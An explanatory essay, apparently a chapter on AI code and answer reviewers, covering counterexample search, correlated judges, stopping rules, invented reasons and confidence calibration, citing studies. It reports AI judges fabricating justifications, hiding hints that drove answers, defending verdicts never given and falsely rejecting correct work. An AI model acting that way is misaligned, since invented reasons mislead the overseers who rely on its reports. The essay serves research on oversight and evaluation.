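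In 82 of the rejections that the filter kept, the fix and the program that the benchmark had labelled correct gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and in 57 of the 64 it supported the fix's output. In those 57 cases the reviewer had been right and the benchmark's label wrong, and running the fix had produced an input that proved it.

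The method also helps a reviewer that leans towards approval. The payment reviewer can write the fix it would want if the branch were faulty, which is to cancel the duplicate charge explicitly, and run both versions with a late answer. If the original charges twice and the corrected version charges once, the reviewer has found the flaw. If both charge once, the original routine probably cancels the duplicate already.

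### Looking up missing facts

Some reasons can only be found outside the work under review. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports that judges of factual answers became more accurate with retrieved passages in every combination tested. One judge's accuracy rose from 44% to 88% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. But *CaseFacts* (2026) reports that accuracy on claims about US Supreme Court decisions fell from 60.0% without web search to 57.4% with it. This may be because a single passage can answer many factual questions, while checking a legal claim requires finding the right precedent and reading it correctly.

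The reviewer also has to check that the evidence it found bears on the claim. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two judges received only passages collected for other claims. Both should have declined to give a verdict, but the smaller one gave verdicts on 43 of 300 claims and the larger one on 21. These verdicts matched the reference labels 63% and 81% of the time, respectively, even though the passages could not justify them.

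A reviewer can check whether a passage affected its verdict by removing the passage and judging again. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that verifiers often keep the same verdict when the supporting evidence is removed, apparently because they rely on what they learned in training.

The payment reviewer only needs to find the setting that names the routine. A search for general advice about payment retries would return plenty of text but not that setting.

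### Letting a proof checker overrule the judge

In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes use a program to settle a question with certainty. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean, a small trusted program, checks that a formal proof establishes its statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers evidence on whether it does. The tool looks for a counterexample to the statement, checks whether the assumptions contradict each other, and drops assumptions one at a time to see whether the proof still works.

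Che and colleagues tried the tool on 1,527 formal statements labeled for whether they matched the informal originals. When they counted only counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, the tool flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were labeled unfaithful. An AI judge working alone had an accuracy of 0.845. Adding the tool's evidence to the judge's prompt left accuracy about the same, at 0.840, because the judge already flagged most of the statements that the tool did.

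They then let a flag from the tool overrule the judge. This changed seven verdicts and improved five of them. The other two concerned versions of a textbook exercise that are labelled faithful, but both statements are false for n = 0, so the tool had found a real problem there too. Seven cases are few, and overall accuracy rose only to 0.847. Still, a reviewer should let a confirmed counterexample decide the verdict rather than weigh it against its impression of the work.

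A lack of findings from the tool means very little. It flagged only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements, because most were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. A formal proof about the payment program would have a similar limit. It could show that the program charges once with a particular routine, but someone would still have to establish that the live system uses that routine.

### Asking for a second review

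A second reviewer should see the work without the first verdict, so that it can't simply agree. Even the same model may reach a different verdict on a second review. Farrag sampled a second review for 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, and 28 became acceptances. Repetition is particularly useful when each attempt can produce something checkable, such as a counterexample. Deng and colleagues found that extra attempts raised the chance of finding one, and a valid counterexample remains valid however many attempts missed it.

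Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, he estimated their number of independent votes as

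k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and independent judges of that quality would almost never have been wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure for another panel, in which ten judges were worth about 3.5.

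Adding more models helps little, because with this correlation the formula never exceeds 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. A reviewer that has read the payment change twice will probably learn more by testing the late answer than by having another model read the change.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose the payment reviewer starts with a probability of p = 0.70 that the change is sound. It runs a series of independent checks. Each catches 40% of real flaws and never faults sound work. A sound change always passes, and a flawed one passes each check with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, after n clean checks

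p = 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.6ⁿ).

If the checks can detect every flaw, two clean checks raise p to 0.87, four to just under 0.95 and five to 0.97. If none of them can detect a tenth of flaws, the initial 0.30 probability of a flaw splits into 0.03 that no check can reduce and 0.27 that shrinks as before.

| Clean checks | p if every flaw is visible | p if a tenth are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
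| 2 | 0.866 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.947 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.968 | 0.932 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.959 |

If the checks can't detect some flaws, p can never exceed 0.96, and it takes eight checks to reach 0.95. A test that runs with a different configuration from the live one can't detect a flaw that depends on the live configuration.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ran into this problem. Searchers had listened for the aircraft's two underwater beacons. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) explains that they missed the wreck in an area they had covered thoroughly, apparently because both beacons had failed, so more listening would not have found it. Analysts had also drawn a probability map on the assumption that the beacons were silent, and it gave the site a high probability.

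The checks must also be independent. If the five checks are model reviews with errors as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, they provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, which lowers p from 0.97 to roughly 0.87. The calculation also assumes that checks never fault sound work. If each one wrongly faults 5% of sound changes, five checks will raise at least one false alarm on 23% of them, so the reviewer has to confirm a reported fault before it rejects the change.

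The same rule lowers confidence when a reviewer suspects a flaw and can't find it. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that a change is flawed, and its search would find 70% of flaws. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a flaw is

(0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40) = 0.31.

The reviewer should now lean towards approval. If it still reports 60%, it has ignored its own search.

The better the search, the further confidence should fall when it finds nothing. At the 16.1% success rate that Deng and colleagues measured without tools, a failed search would lower the reviewer's 60% confidence only to 56%. At GPT-5.5's 81.5%, it would fall to 22%. At ProofPatch's 5% to 8%, it would fall to 58% or 59%. These average rates may overstate the search's chance of success, because they include easy flaws that the reviewer would have noticed on its first reading. If the 60% already accounts for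 that reading finding nothing, the reviewer shouldn't count it again.

### When to stop

The reviewer stops searching once it confirms a flaw. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that running checks in sequence and stopping at the first rejection saves work without changing how often candidates pass. If the reviewer finds no flaw, it has to decide whether another check is worth the effort. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) treats this question for an agent that may act on stored information. Another check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does and the expected benefit outweighs the effort.

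For the payment change, suppose a double-charging fault would cost $1,000 and an engineer can trace the branch for $50. Approval is then the cheaper choice once p is above 0.95. After two clean checks p is 0.87, so the reviewer would send the change to the engineer. A third clean check would raise p to about 0.92, and the reviewer would still send it. The third check could instead find a flaw and save the engineer's $50, but the chance of that is about 5%, so the check is worth less than $3.

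Three more checks together are worth their cost of at most $9, even though a single $3 check looks like a waste. If all three are clean, p reaches 0.97 and the reviewer can approve. The expected cost of the decision falls from $50 to about $29, including the cost of faults that would still be missed.

A rule that looks only one step ahead can therefore stop too early. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) uses such a rule for systems that check and repair their own work, which stop when the expected gain from one more round falls below a threshold. It also describes how continuing too long can lead to more of the work passing the check while less of it is correct. A reviewer that keeps adjusting a test until it gives the expected answer runs the same risk.

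Computing costs are often minor. Deng and colleagues estimated that the models' output cost between less than a tenth of a cent and $1.13 per program. A person's time costs more, and Trębacz and colleagues count it when deciding whether to report a finding. The expected benefit has to exceed the cost of checking the finding and the expected damage from a false alarm. A machine check that costs a few cents can be worth running just to spare someone a pointless investigation.

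A reviewer will often run out of new kinds of check before it runs out of money. The payment reviewer should stop when every remaining check uses the test configuration and only the live configuration could settle the question. Someone with access to the live configuration could probably look up the routine in a few minutes.

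## Why the reviewer must not invent a reason

Suppose the payment reviewer has run out of useful checks. It still thinks the change is sound but doesn't know which routine handles a late answer from the bank. The report form requires a reason, and the reviewer could easily write, "The late-answer routine cancels the duplicate charge, so no customer pays twice." A sound program would do this, and this one may too. But the reviewer hasn't seen the routine, and an engineer who believes the sentence has no reason to check the routine.

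A language model produces text that fits what came before. After a verdict and a heading for reasons, a plausible reason usually fits better than an admission that there is none. In an experiment described in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When they asked which option it had chosen, with no choice recorded in the conversation, its answers were spread across all ten. When they wrote a choice into the conversation, the model reported it with about 99.9% probability, and its explanations matched whichever choice they had written. If they also supplied a reason in advance, the model gave that reason. A reviewer that writes its verdict first has no written reason to look up, so it has to construct one.

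A reviewer can invent a reason without intending to deceive. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares this to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries give fluent, false explanations of their own behaviour and believe them.

### False reasons, and true ones that played no part

An invented reason may be false, as when the late-answer routine doesn't cancel anything. It may also be true but have had nothing to do with the verdict. Suppose the reviewer leans towards approval because the code is tidy, but gives as its reason that the program never retries more than once. An engineer can confirm this in a minute and will then probably trust the approval more, even though the retry limit has no bearing on late answers.

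The overseer can check whether a reason is false by comparing it with the work, but checking whether it led to the verdict requires changing the thing it mentions and seeing whether the verdict changes. For example, if the reviewer says it approved a program because of its retry limit, but would also approve the program with the limit changed to five, the limit wasn't its reason.

The overseer should usually care more about whether the stated reason is false than about whether it drove the verdict. A true and sufficiently strong reason supports the verdict however the reviewer reached it, just as a proof is valid even if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. But what drove the verdict matters when people use the stated reason to predict the reviewer's later verdicts. For example, a programmer who fixes the stated fault expects the next version to pass.

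### Asking for reasons can change the verdict

Jin and Chen measured what a request for reasons does to code reviews. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each. Five models judged the programs without running them, under three prompts. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, and another also asked for a short explanation. The fullest asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and corrected code. These are the results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 tasks:

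| Model | False rejections: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False acceptances, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4%, 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4%, 1.2%, 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5%, 7.3%, 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1%, 6.7%, 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7%, 14.6%, 4.9% |

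GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 43 to 120, while its false acceptances fell from 4 to none. The effect on the other models was weaker or less consistent. With an explanation alone, Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs, and Mistral accepted more than twice as many buggy ones. Asking for a fix was more consistently harmful, since all five models rejected more correct programs under the fullest prompt than when they gave only a verdict.

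All three prompts put the verdict first, so the explanation can't have influenced it. The effect must come from the request itself. Asking for corrected code probably implies that the code is wrong, and Jin and Chen warn that richer prompts may signal stricter standards.

They then sorted the 4,190 reasons the models gave for false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims of a logic error, often without a counterexample. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2% were claims of a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where it should be "at most", and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of the reasons were the sort a programmer would take seriously.

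Some explanations contradicted their verdicts. An AI evaluator found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's reviews, and in 93% of them GPT-4o had rejected a program while its explanation described the code as correct. When Gemini contradicted itself, it mostly approved programs while listing defects in them.

### Newer reviewers do it less

All five of those models are now old. Farrag repeated the experiment on six newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

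| Scoring | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study: older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels audited with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, after further checks for defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The increase in false rejections is much smaller in percentage points but about the same in relative terms, with rates roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the verdict-only rate in every row. Stronger models were less affected. On the audited programs, the increase was 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5.

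The last row of the table differs from the one above it mainly because many rejections were right. Farrag examined the rejected programs that were supposedly correct and found 39 more with real defects. A reviewer had named the defect in 29 of them. So some of Jin and Chen's 4,190 reasons were probably true too, especially as their set repeats the same few programs many times. Eight programs that fail stronger tests appear in 46 of its pairs.

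When a reviewer rejected a program with a planted bug, its explanation identified the bug 99.5% of the time, according to AI judges that also passed a set of control questions. Jin and Chen had reported that explanations matched the benchmark's category of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, but a reviewer can point to the right line and still call the bug "missing logic" where the benchmark calls it a "wrong value". These reviewers seem to invent reasons mostly when there is nothing to find. Invented reasons can lead to harmful fixes. Of the fixes the reviewers proposed for programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, 28.9% broke the program or failed to run.

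*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found a similar trade-off in mechanics. It tested models on pairs of problems, one sound and one with a fact changed to make it impossible. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers replaced the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three models then rejected more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer sound ones.

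### Right that something is wrong, wrong about what

A false reason can also accompany a correct rejection. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review a correct and a buggy version of each of 114 circuit designs written in Verilog. Eleven models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy versions, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. He then had AI judges audit the explanations for 1,309 correct rejections, and a person checked every explanation the judges labelled false. Of these 1,309 explanations, 94% named the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41%.

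In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a circuit with a faulty reset, but they cited a legal piece of syntax as the fault and never mentioned the reset. A rejection with no reason would have been more useful, because an engineer who looks up the syntax will find that the complaint is wrong and may then approve the circuit.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested separately whether models notice an error and whether they can locate it. They took 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had marked every step correct, and replaced one middle step in each with a plausible one that didn't follow. Three models read each altered solution and gave the number of the bad step, or −1 if they found none. The models also read the original solutions.

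| Judge | Reported an error in an altered solution | Named the right step | Reported an error in a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

In 26% to 33% of the altered solutions, the judge was right that there was an error but named the wrong step. Some of those detections must have been luck, because the judges also often reported errors in flawless solutions. Others were close. When a judge reported an error, the step it named was within two steps of the true one 76% to 81% of the time. Reporting that there was probably an error around the named step would therefore often have been correct, even when the error was not in that step.

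The number of steps in each solution could explain the false alarms in the last column, so they don't quite prove that asking for a location makes models invent errors. When Mittal and Arike showed the judges a single correct step with the steps before it, and asked only whether it followed, GPT-4.1 still wrongly faulted 11.4% of these steps. A typical solution has 13 steps. If GPT-4.1 faulted each one independently at that rate, it would find an error in about 79% of flawless solutions (1 − 0.886¹³), which is more than it actually did. Whatever the cause, the option of answering −1 didn't prevent the false alarms.

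Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to score how complete the remaining reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1, which could see the missing steps, gave an average reference score of 2.2. A second model may fail to notice that a justification skips the step that matters. For example, an account of the payment change that covers every path except the late answer could look complete to it.

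### Explaining a preference that has no basis

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges on cases with almost nothing to explain. In most of their experiments, one model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and five small open models had to pick the better one or declare a tie, then explain their choice. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels. The judges saw no labels, labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program, the same labels swapped, or an uninformative badge.

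They also compared three prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked the judge for a verdict and a brief explanation. In the criteria prompt, they told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the evidence-first prompt, they told it to write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, before giving any verdict. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without adding to them.

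Without labels, the judges almost never declared a tie under the plain prompt, although it offered that option. For nearly every pair, they preferred one of two equivalent texts and explained why it was better. They declared a tie in 71% to 84% of cases under the criteria prompt and in 82% to 94% under the evidence-first prompt.

In another test, the judges saw swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then learned the true labels. They changed 75% to 85% of their verdicts under the plain and criteria prompts, and 5% to 22% under the evidence-first prompt. Ties may explain part of that difference, since a judge with no preference has less to reverse.

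The criteria prompt did worst when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Under that prompt, 48% to 70% of explanations echoed the padding, for instance by praising the longer summary's detail, compared with 30% to 55% under the plain prompt and 15% to 26% under the evidence-first prompt. A list of criteria gives a judge more respectable-sounding reasons to cite for a preference that it has for other reasons.

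This evidence has clear weaknesses. The models are small and old, and Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also measure how far explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same, and report scores from 0.75 to 0.81. Unrelated texts should score about 0.5 on that scale, so two explanations of the same verdict would differ more than unrelated texts do, which is hard to believe. The results on ties don't depend on that measure.

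### Does written reasoning show what drove the verdict?

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' reasoning was faithful, using questions about social stereotypes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the models often gave answers driven by a stereotype and justified them without mentioning the feature of the person that had triggered it.

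Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2025. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so an overseer shouldn't take length as a sign of faithfulness.

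Later work suggests that training affects how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed for fewer than 18% of sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, depended much more on their written steps. The test may understate faithfulness, because an answer can stay the same when another sentence makes the same point as the one removed.

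A model can defend a verdict it never gave. In an example from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 preferred one of two responses and called the other unhelpful and repetitive. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring the rejected response and asked why. The model then praised that response as clear and focused. This was unusual; the model caught 99 of 100 such switches when its original choice was still in the conversation.

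### When asking for reasons helps

The natural objection is that people think better when they have to explain themselves, and that models should too. Good evidence supports this when the reasoning comes before the verdict.

Mahmud's standard form put the verdict before the reason. On three models that normally gave short answers, he varied the order of the two fields and, separately, whether the prompt included an instruction to trace the circuit step by step. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Adding the tracing instruction while keeping the verdict first tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. With both changes, the three models gained 11 to 16 points, mostly because they made fewer false rejections. GPT-4.1 rose from 70% to 86%. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

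Mahmud also found 15 responses in which Gemma 4 contradicted itself when it gave its verdict first. It labelled a circuit correct, then worked through the logic and concluded in its explanation that the circuit was buggy. The explanation was better than the verdict, but the model had already given the verdict. When it gave its reason first, it got all 15 right.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without first explaining it, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved on hard comparisons. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) likewise finds that small judges have more to gain from explicit reasoning than larger ones. The order may matter partly because models favour an initial answer they can still see, a tendency *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*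 (2025) describes. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, did find judges that opened with one verdict and reasoned their way to the other, but on no more than 5.5% of pairs.

Even reasons that come after the verdict can be useful enough to a programmer to justify some extra false rejections. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 submissions were buggy, his reviewers would catch 9.9 of them whether or not the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. Asking would produce about two more false rejections, but also about nine fixes that pass the task's tests. A programmer may well accept that, but an automatic process that uses only the verdict would get the extra false rejections and no benefit.

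### What a request for reasons should allow

The request should ask for evidence before the verdict and shouldn't assume there is a flaw. "What did you check, and what did you find?" is better than "Where is the error?" The request for a fix can come after the reviewer has rejected the work. Farrag notes that nobody has yet tested this two-step version with these prompts, but it would at least avoid suggesting that something needs fixing.

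The form should also accept "none found" as a complete answer, with any verdict. If the form requires a reason, or the process sends the report back until it contains one, reviewers who have no reason will invent one. But allowing "none found" is not enough. Mittal and Arike's judges could answer −1 and Tapwal and colleagues' judges could declare a tie, yet they often gave a specific answer anyway. The judges of summaries used the option regularly only after the order of work changed.

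If the reviewer gives a reason, it should be specific enough that someone could check it and find it wrong. Jin and Chen suggest that a rejection should cite the exact requirement the code violates and give an input on which the code fails. They also suggest that reviewers should keep possible risks separate from confirmed violations. This would still allow for the 29 cases in which a reviewer named a real defect that the benchmark's tests had missed. A reviewer that has only a suspicion can report it as a suspicion.

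A reviewer can't rely on rereading its own reasons to catch the invented ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write deliberately flawed justifications and later to judge them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.79 when the answer was also wrong, but 0.58 when the answer was right. GPT-5 did no better than chance when the answer was right. A correct conclusion seems to make a bad argument harder to spot, so a reviewer with the right verdict may be more likely to miss an invented reason. Comparing each reason with the work is safer, and developers can train reviewers with rewards that penalise invented problems.

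"None found" could become an excuse for not looking, so the reviewer should list what it checked. For the payment change, it can report that the tests pass and that it traced the ordinary path and both outcomes of the second attempt. It should enter "none found" under reasons to believe a late answer is safe, and name the branch it couldn't trace.

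## Estimating confidence when no reason can be given

The payment reviewer has entered "none found" under reasons, but the overseer still has to decide what to do with the change, and a probability would help. There is no argument to inspect, so the only way to check a figure such as 0.8 is to collect many of the reviewer's verdicts and compare its confidence with how often it was right.

### Calibration and discrimination

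An overseer wants confidence scores to be well calibrated. The scores should also discriminate, which means that right verdicts get higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of verdicts in each bin:

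ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidences assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

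Suppose that three reviewers each give ten verdicts, of which seven are right.

| Reviewer | Confidence in the seven right verdicts | Confidence in the three wrong verdicts | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 for all | 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 for all | 0.85 for all | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.9 for four, 0.6 for three | 0.9 for one, 0.6 for two | 0.05 | 0.62 |

B's error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. C was right four times out of five at 0.9 and three times out of five at 0.6, so its error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. C's 7 right and 3 wrong verdicts form 21 right-wrong pairs. C ranks 8 pairs correctly, ties 10 and reverses 3. Counting each tie as half gives (8 + 5) ÷ 21 = 0.62.

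Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which verdicts to check. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, refuse to rank methods by expected calibration error (ECE). They prefer measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, point out that ECE also changes with the width of the bins used to group the probabilities.

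B is more useful than its ECE suggests, because its scores are easy to repair. An overseer who has checked some of B's past verdicts can learn that 0.95 means "right" and 0.85 means "wrong". Agnihotri and Kapoor do this with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled cases and replaces each probability p with

σ(a × log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. If a is positive, the order of the verdicts doesn't change, and neither does AUROC. So an overseer can fix poor calibration with a modest number of labelled cases, but has to find a better signal if discrimination is poor.

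### The probability on the verdict token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "approve" 0.60 and "reject" 0.15, its confidence in approval is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Reading these probabilities takes no extra computation. When Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on three sets of human preferences between pairs of answers, token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.80 and ECEs from 0.09 to 0.24, mostly because the models were overconfident.

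Token probabilities are often unavailable or useless as a measure of confidence. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) note in *VERDI* that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided none for Claude, and OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini for its verdict in a structured format, at least 99% of the probabilities were above 0.999. On three Qwen models the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Training models to follow instructions may be part of the cause. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that many models trained this way put nearly all the probability on one answer, whatever the question.

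### Confidence in words or numbers

The overseer can also ask the reviewer how sure it is, which works with any model and uses a few extra tokens. RADAR's score out of 10 is a self-reported confidence of this kind.

Stated confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for ranking verdicts by how likely they are to be right. In ten of Badshah and colleagues' twelve combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.502. Llama-3.1-70B on the RewardBench dataset had an ECE of only 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.485. Like reviewer A, it was about as confident as it should have been on average, but its confidence in a particular verdict didn't indicate whether that verdict was right.

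*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model that states its confidence reports its token probabilities or evaluates its answer afresh. Stated confidence and token probabilities did not rank the verdicts of Badshah and colleagues' judges equally well, so those judges can't have been reporting their token probabilities accurately.

Other comparisons favour stated confidence. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of answers. The average gap between confidence and results was 0.12 for the probabilities it stated and 0.27 for its token probabilities. But when it put the chance that the first answer was better at about 69%, that answer was better only 46% of the time. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which signal looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers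 are identical. An overseer should therefore test the exact wording and format it plans to use.

### Agreement across repeated reviews

If the reviewer judges the same work ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and approves it eight times, the overseer can use 0.8 as the confidence. This needs no access to token probabilities but takes ten reviews instead of one.

Radharapu and colleagues used agreement across ten samples to estimate the confidence of six judges on questions with known answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, and for five of the six judges it was worse than that of stated confidence. Agreement has done better at ranking answers in some other settings, especially when models reason at length.

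Estimating confidence from agreement across repeated reviews fails when the reviewer makes the same mistake every time. Ten reviews of the payment change would probably all get stuck at the same layers of configuration, and all ten might approve. The score would then be 1.0, even though none of the reviews had traced the routine that matters.

### Simulated Annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start from the observation that people trust a human judgment more when several people agree on it. They imitate this by showing the judge a few examples of one person's past choices before it judges a new pair of answers, then repeating the process with another person's choices. With N simulated people, the confidence in a verdict is the average of its token probabilities:

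confidence = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (probability of the verdict, given person j's examples).

Jung and colleagues used five people with five examples each, so the method needs 25 labelled examples and five runs with longer prompts. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, the method lowered the ECE from 0.217 with the plain token probability to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. On summaries, it lowered the ECE from 0.196 to 0.039 but raised the AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.755.

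The simulated people seem to matter less than the method's name suggests. When Jung and colleagues kept the examples but assigned the preferences at random, the expected calibration error was still only 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on summaries. At least three quarters of the improvement in calibration therefore came from averaging over different prompts, which doesn't require human preferences.

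*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where verdicts with higher scores agreed with people less often. The method estimates whether people would agree with the judge, but the overseer may want to know whether the judge is right. Most engineers might approve the payment change at a glance and be wrong.

### Asking in both orders

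Judges that compare two answers often favour whichever comes first or second. Badshah and colleagues swap the order to stop this habit from passing as confidence. Their method, Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE), averages the two probabilities that the judge gives to the same answer. If the judge gives an answer 0.95 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, the average is

p̄ = (0.95 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

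The first reading alone would have looked almost certain. The uncertainty score is the entropy, −[p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)], which is highest at p̄ = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. With two possible answers, the score falls as the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ rises, so both measures rank cases by confidence in the same order.

These are the results for one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences:

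| Signal | Readings of the pair | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Simulated Annotators | 5 | 0.182 | 0.600 |
| BPE | 2 | 0.174 | 0.777 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Simulated Annotators because Badshah and colleagues counted the five simulated people's votes instead of averaging their probabilities. The score could therefore only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, which produced many ties. BPE's improvement over plain token probability was also unusually large here. For Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena, another set of human preferences, BPE raised the AUROC by 0.001.

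BPE requires access to token probabilities. It corrects only for order, so a judge that favours long answers will still pick the longer one in either position. A score near 0.5 can also come from either near-even probabilities in both orders or a strong preference for one position. A reviewer that judges a single change has no pair to swap, but it can swap the order of "approve" and "reject" in the question. Agnihotri and Kapoor average over option orders in this way.

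### Learning which verdicts to trust

An overseer with enough labelled verdicts can train a second, much smaller model to estimate confidence. Jin and colleagues start with the five simulated people and run the judge on each case with every possible selection of one or more of each person's five examples. That makes 31 selections per person, or 155 runs per case. A small neural network turns the probabilities from these runs into one confidence score. Its training uses pairs of past cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and penalizes the network unless it scores the first higher by a set margin.

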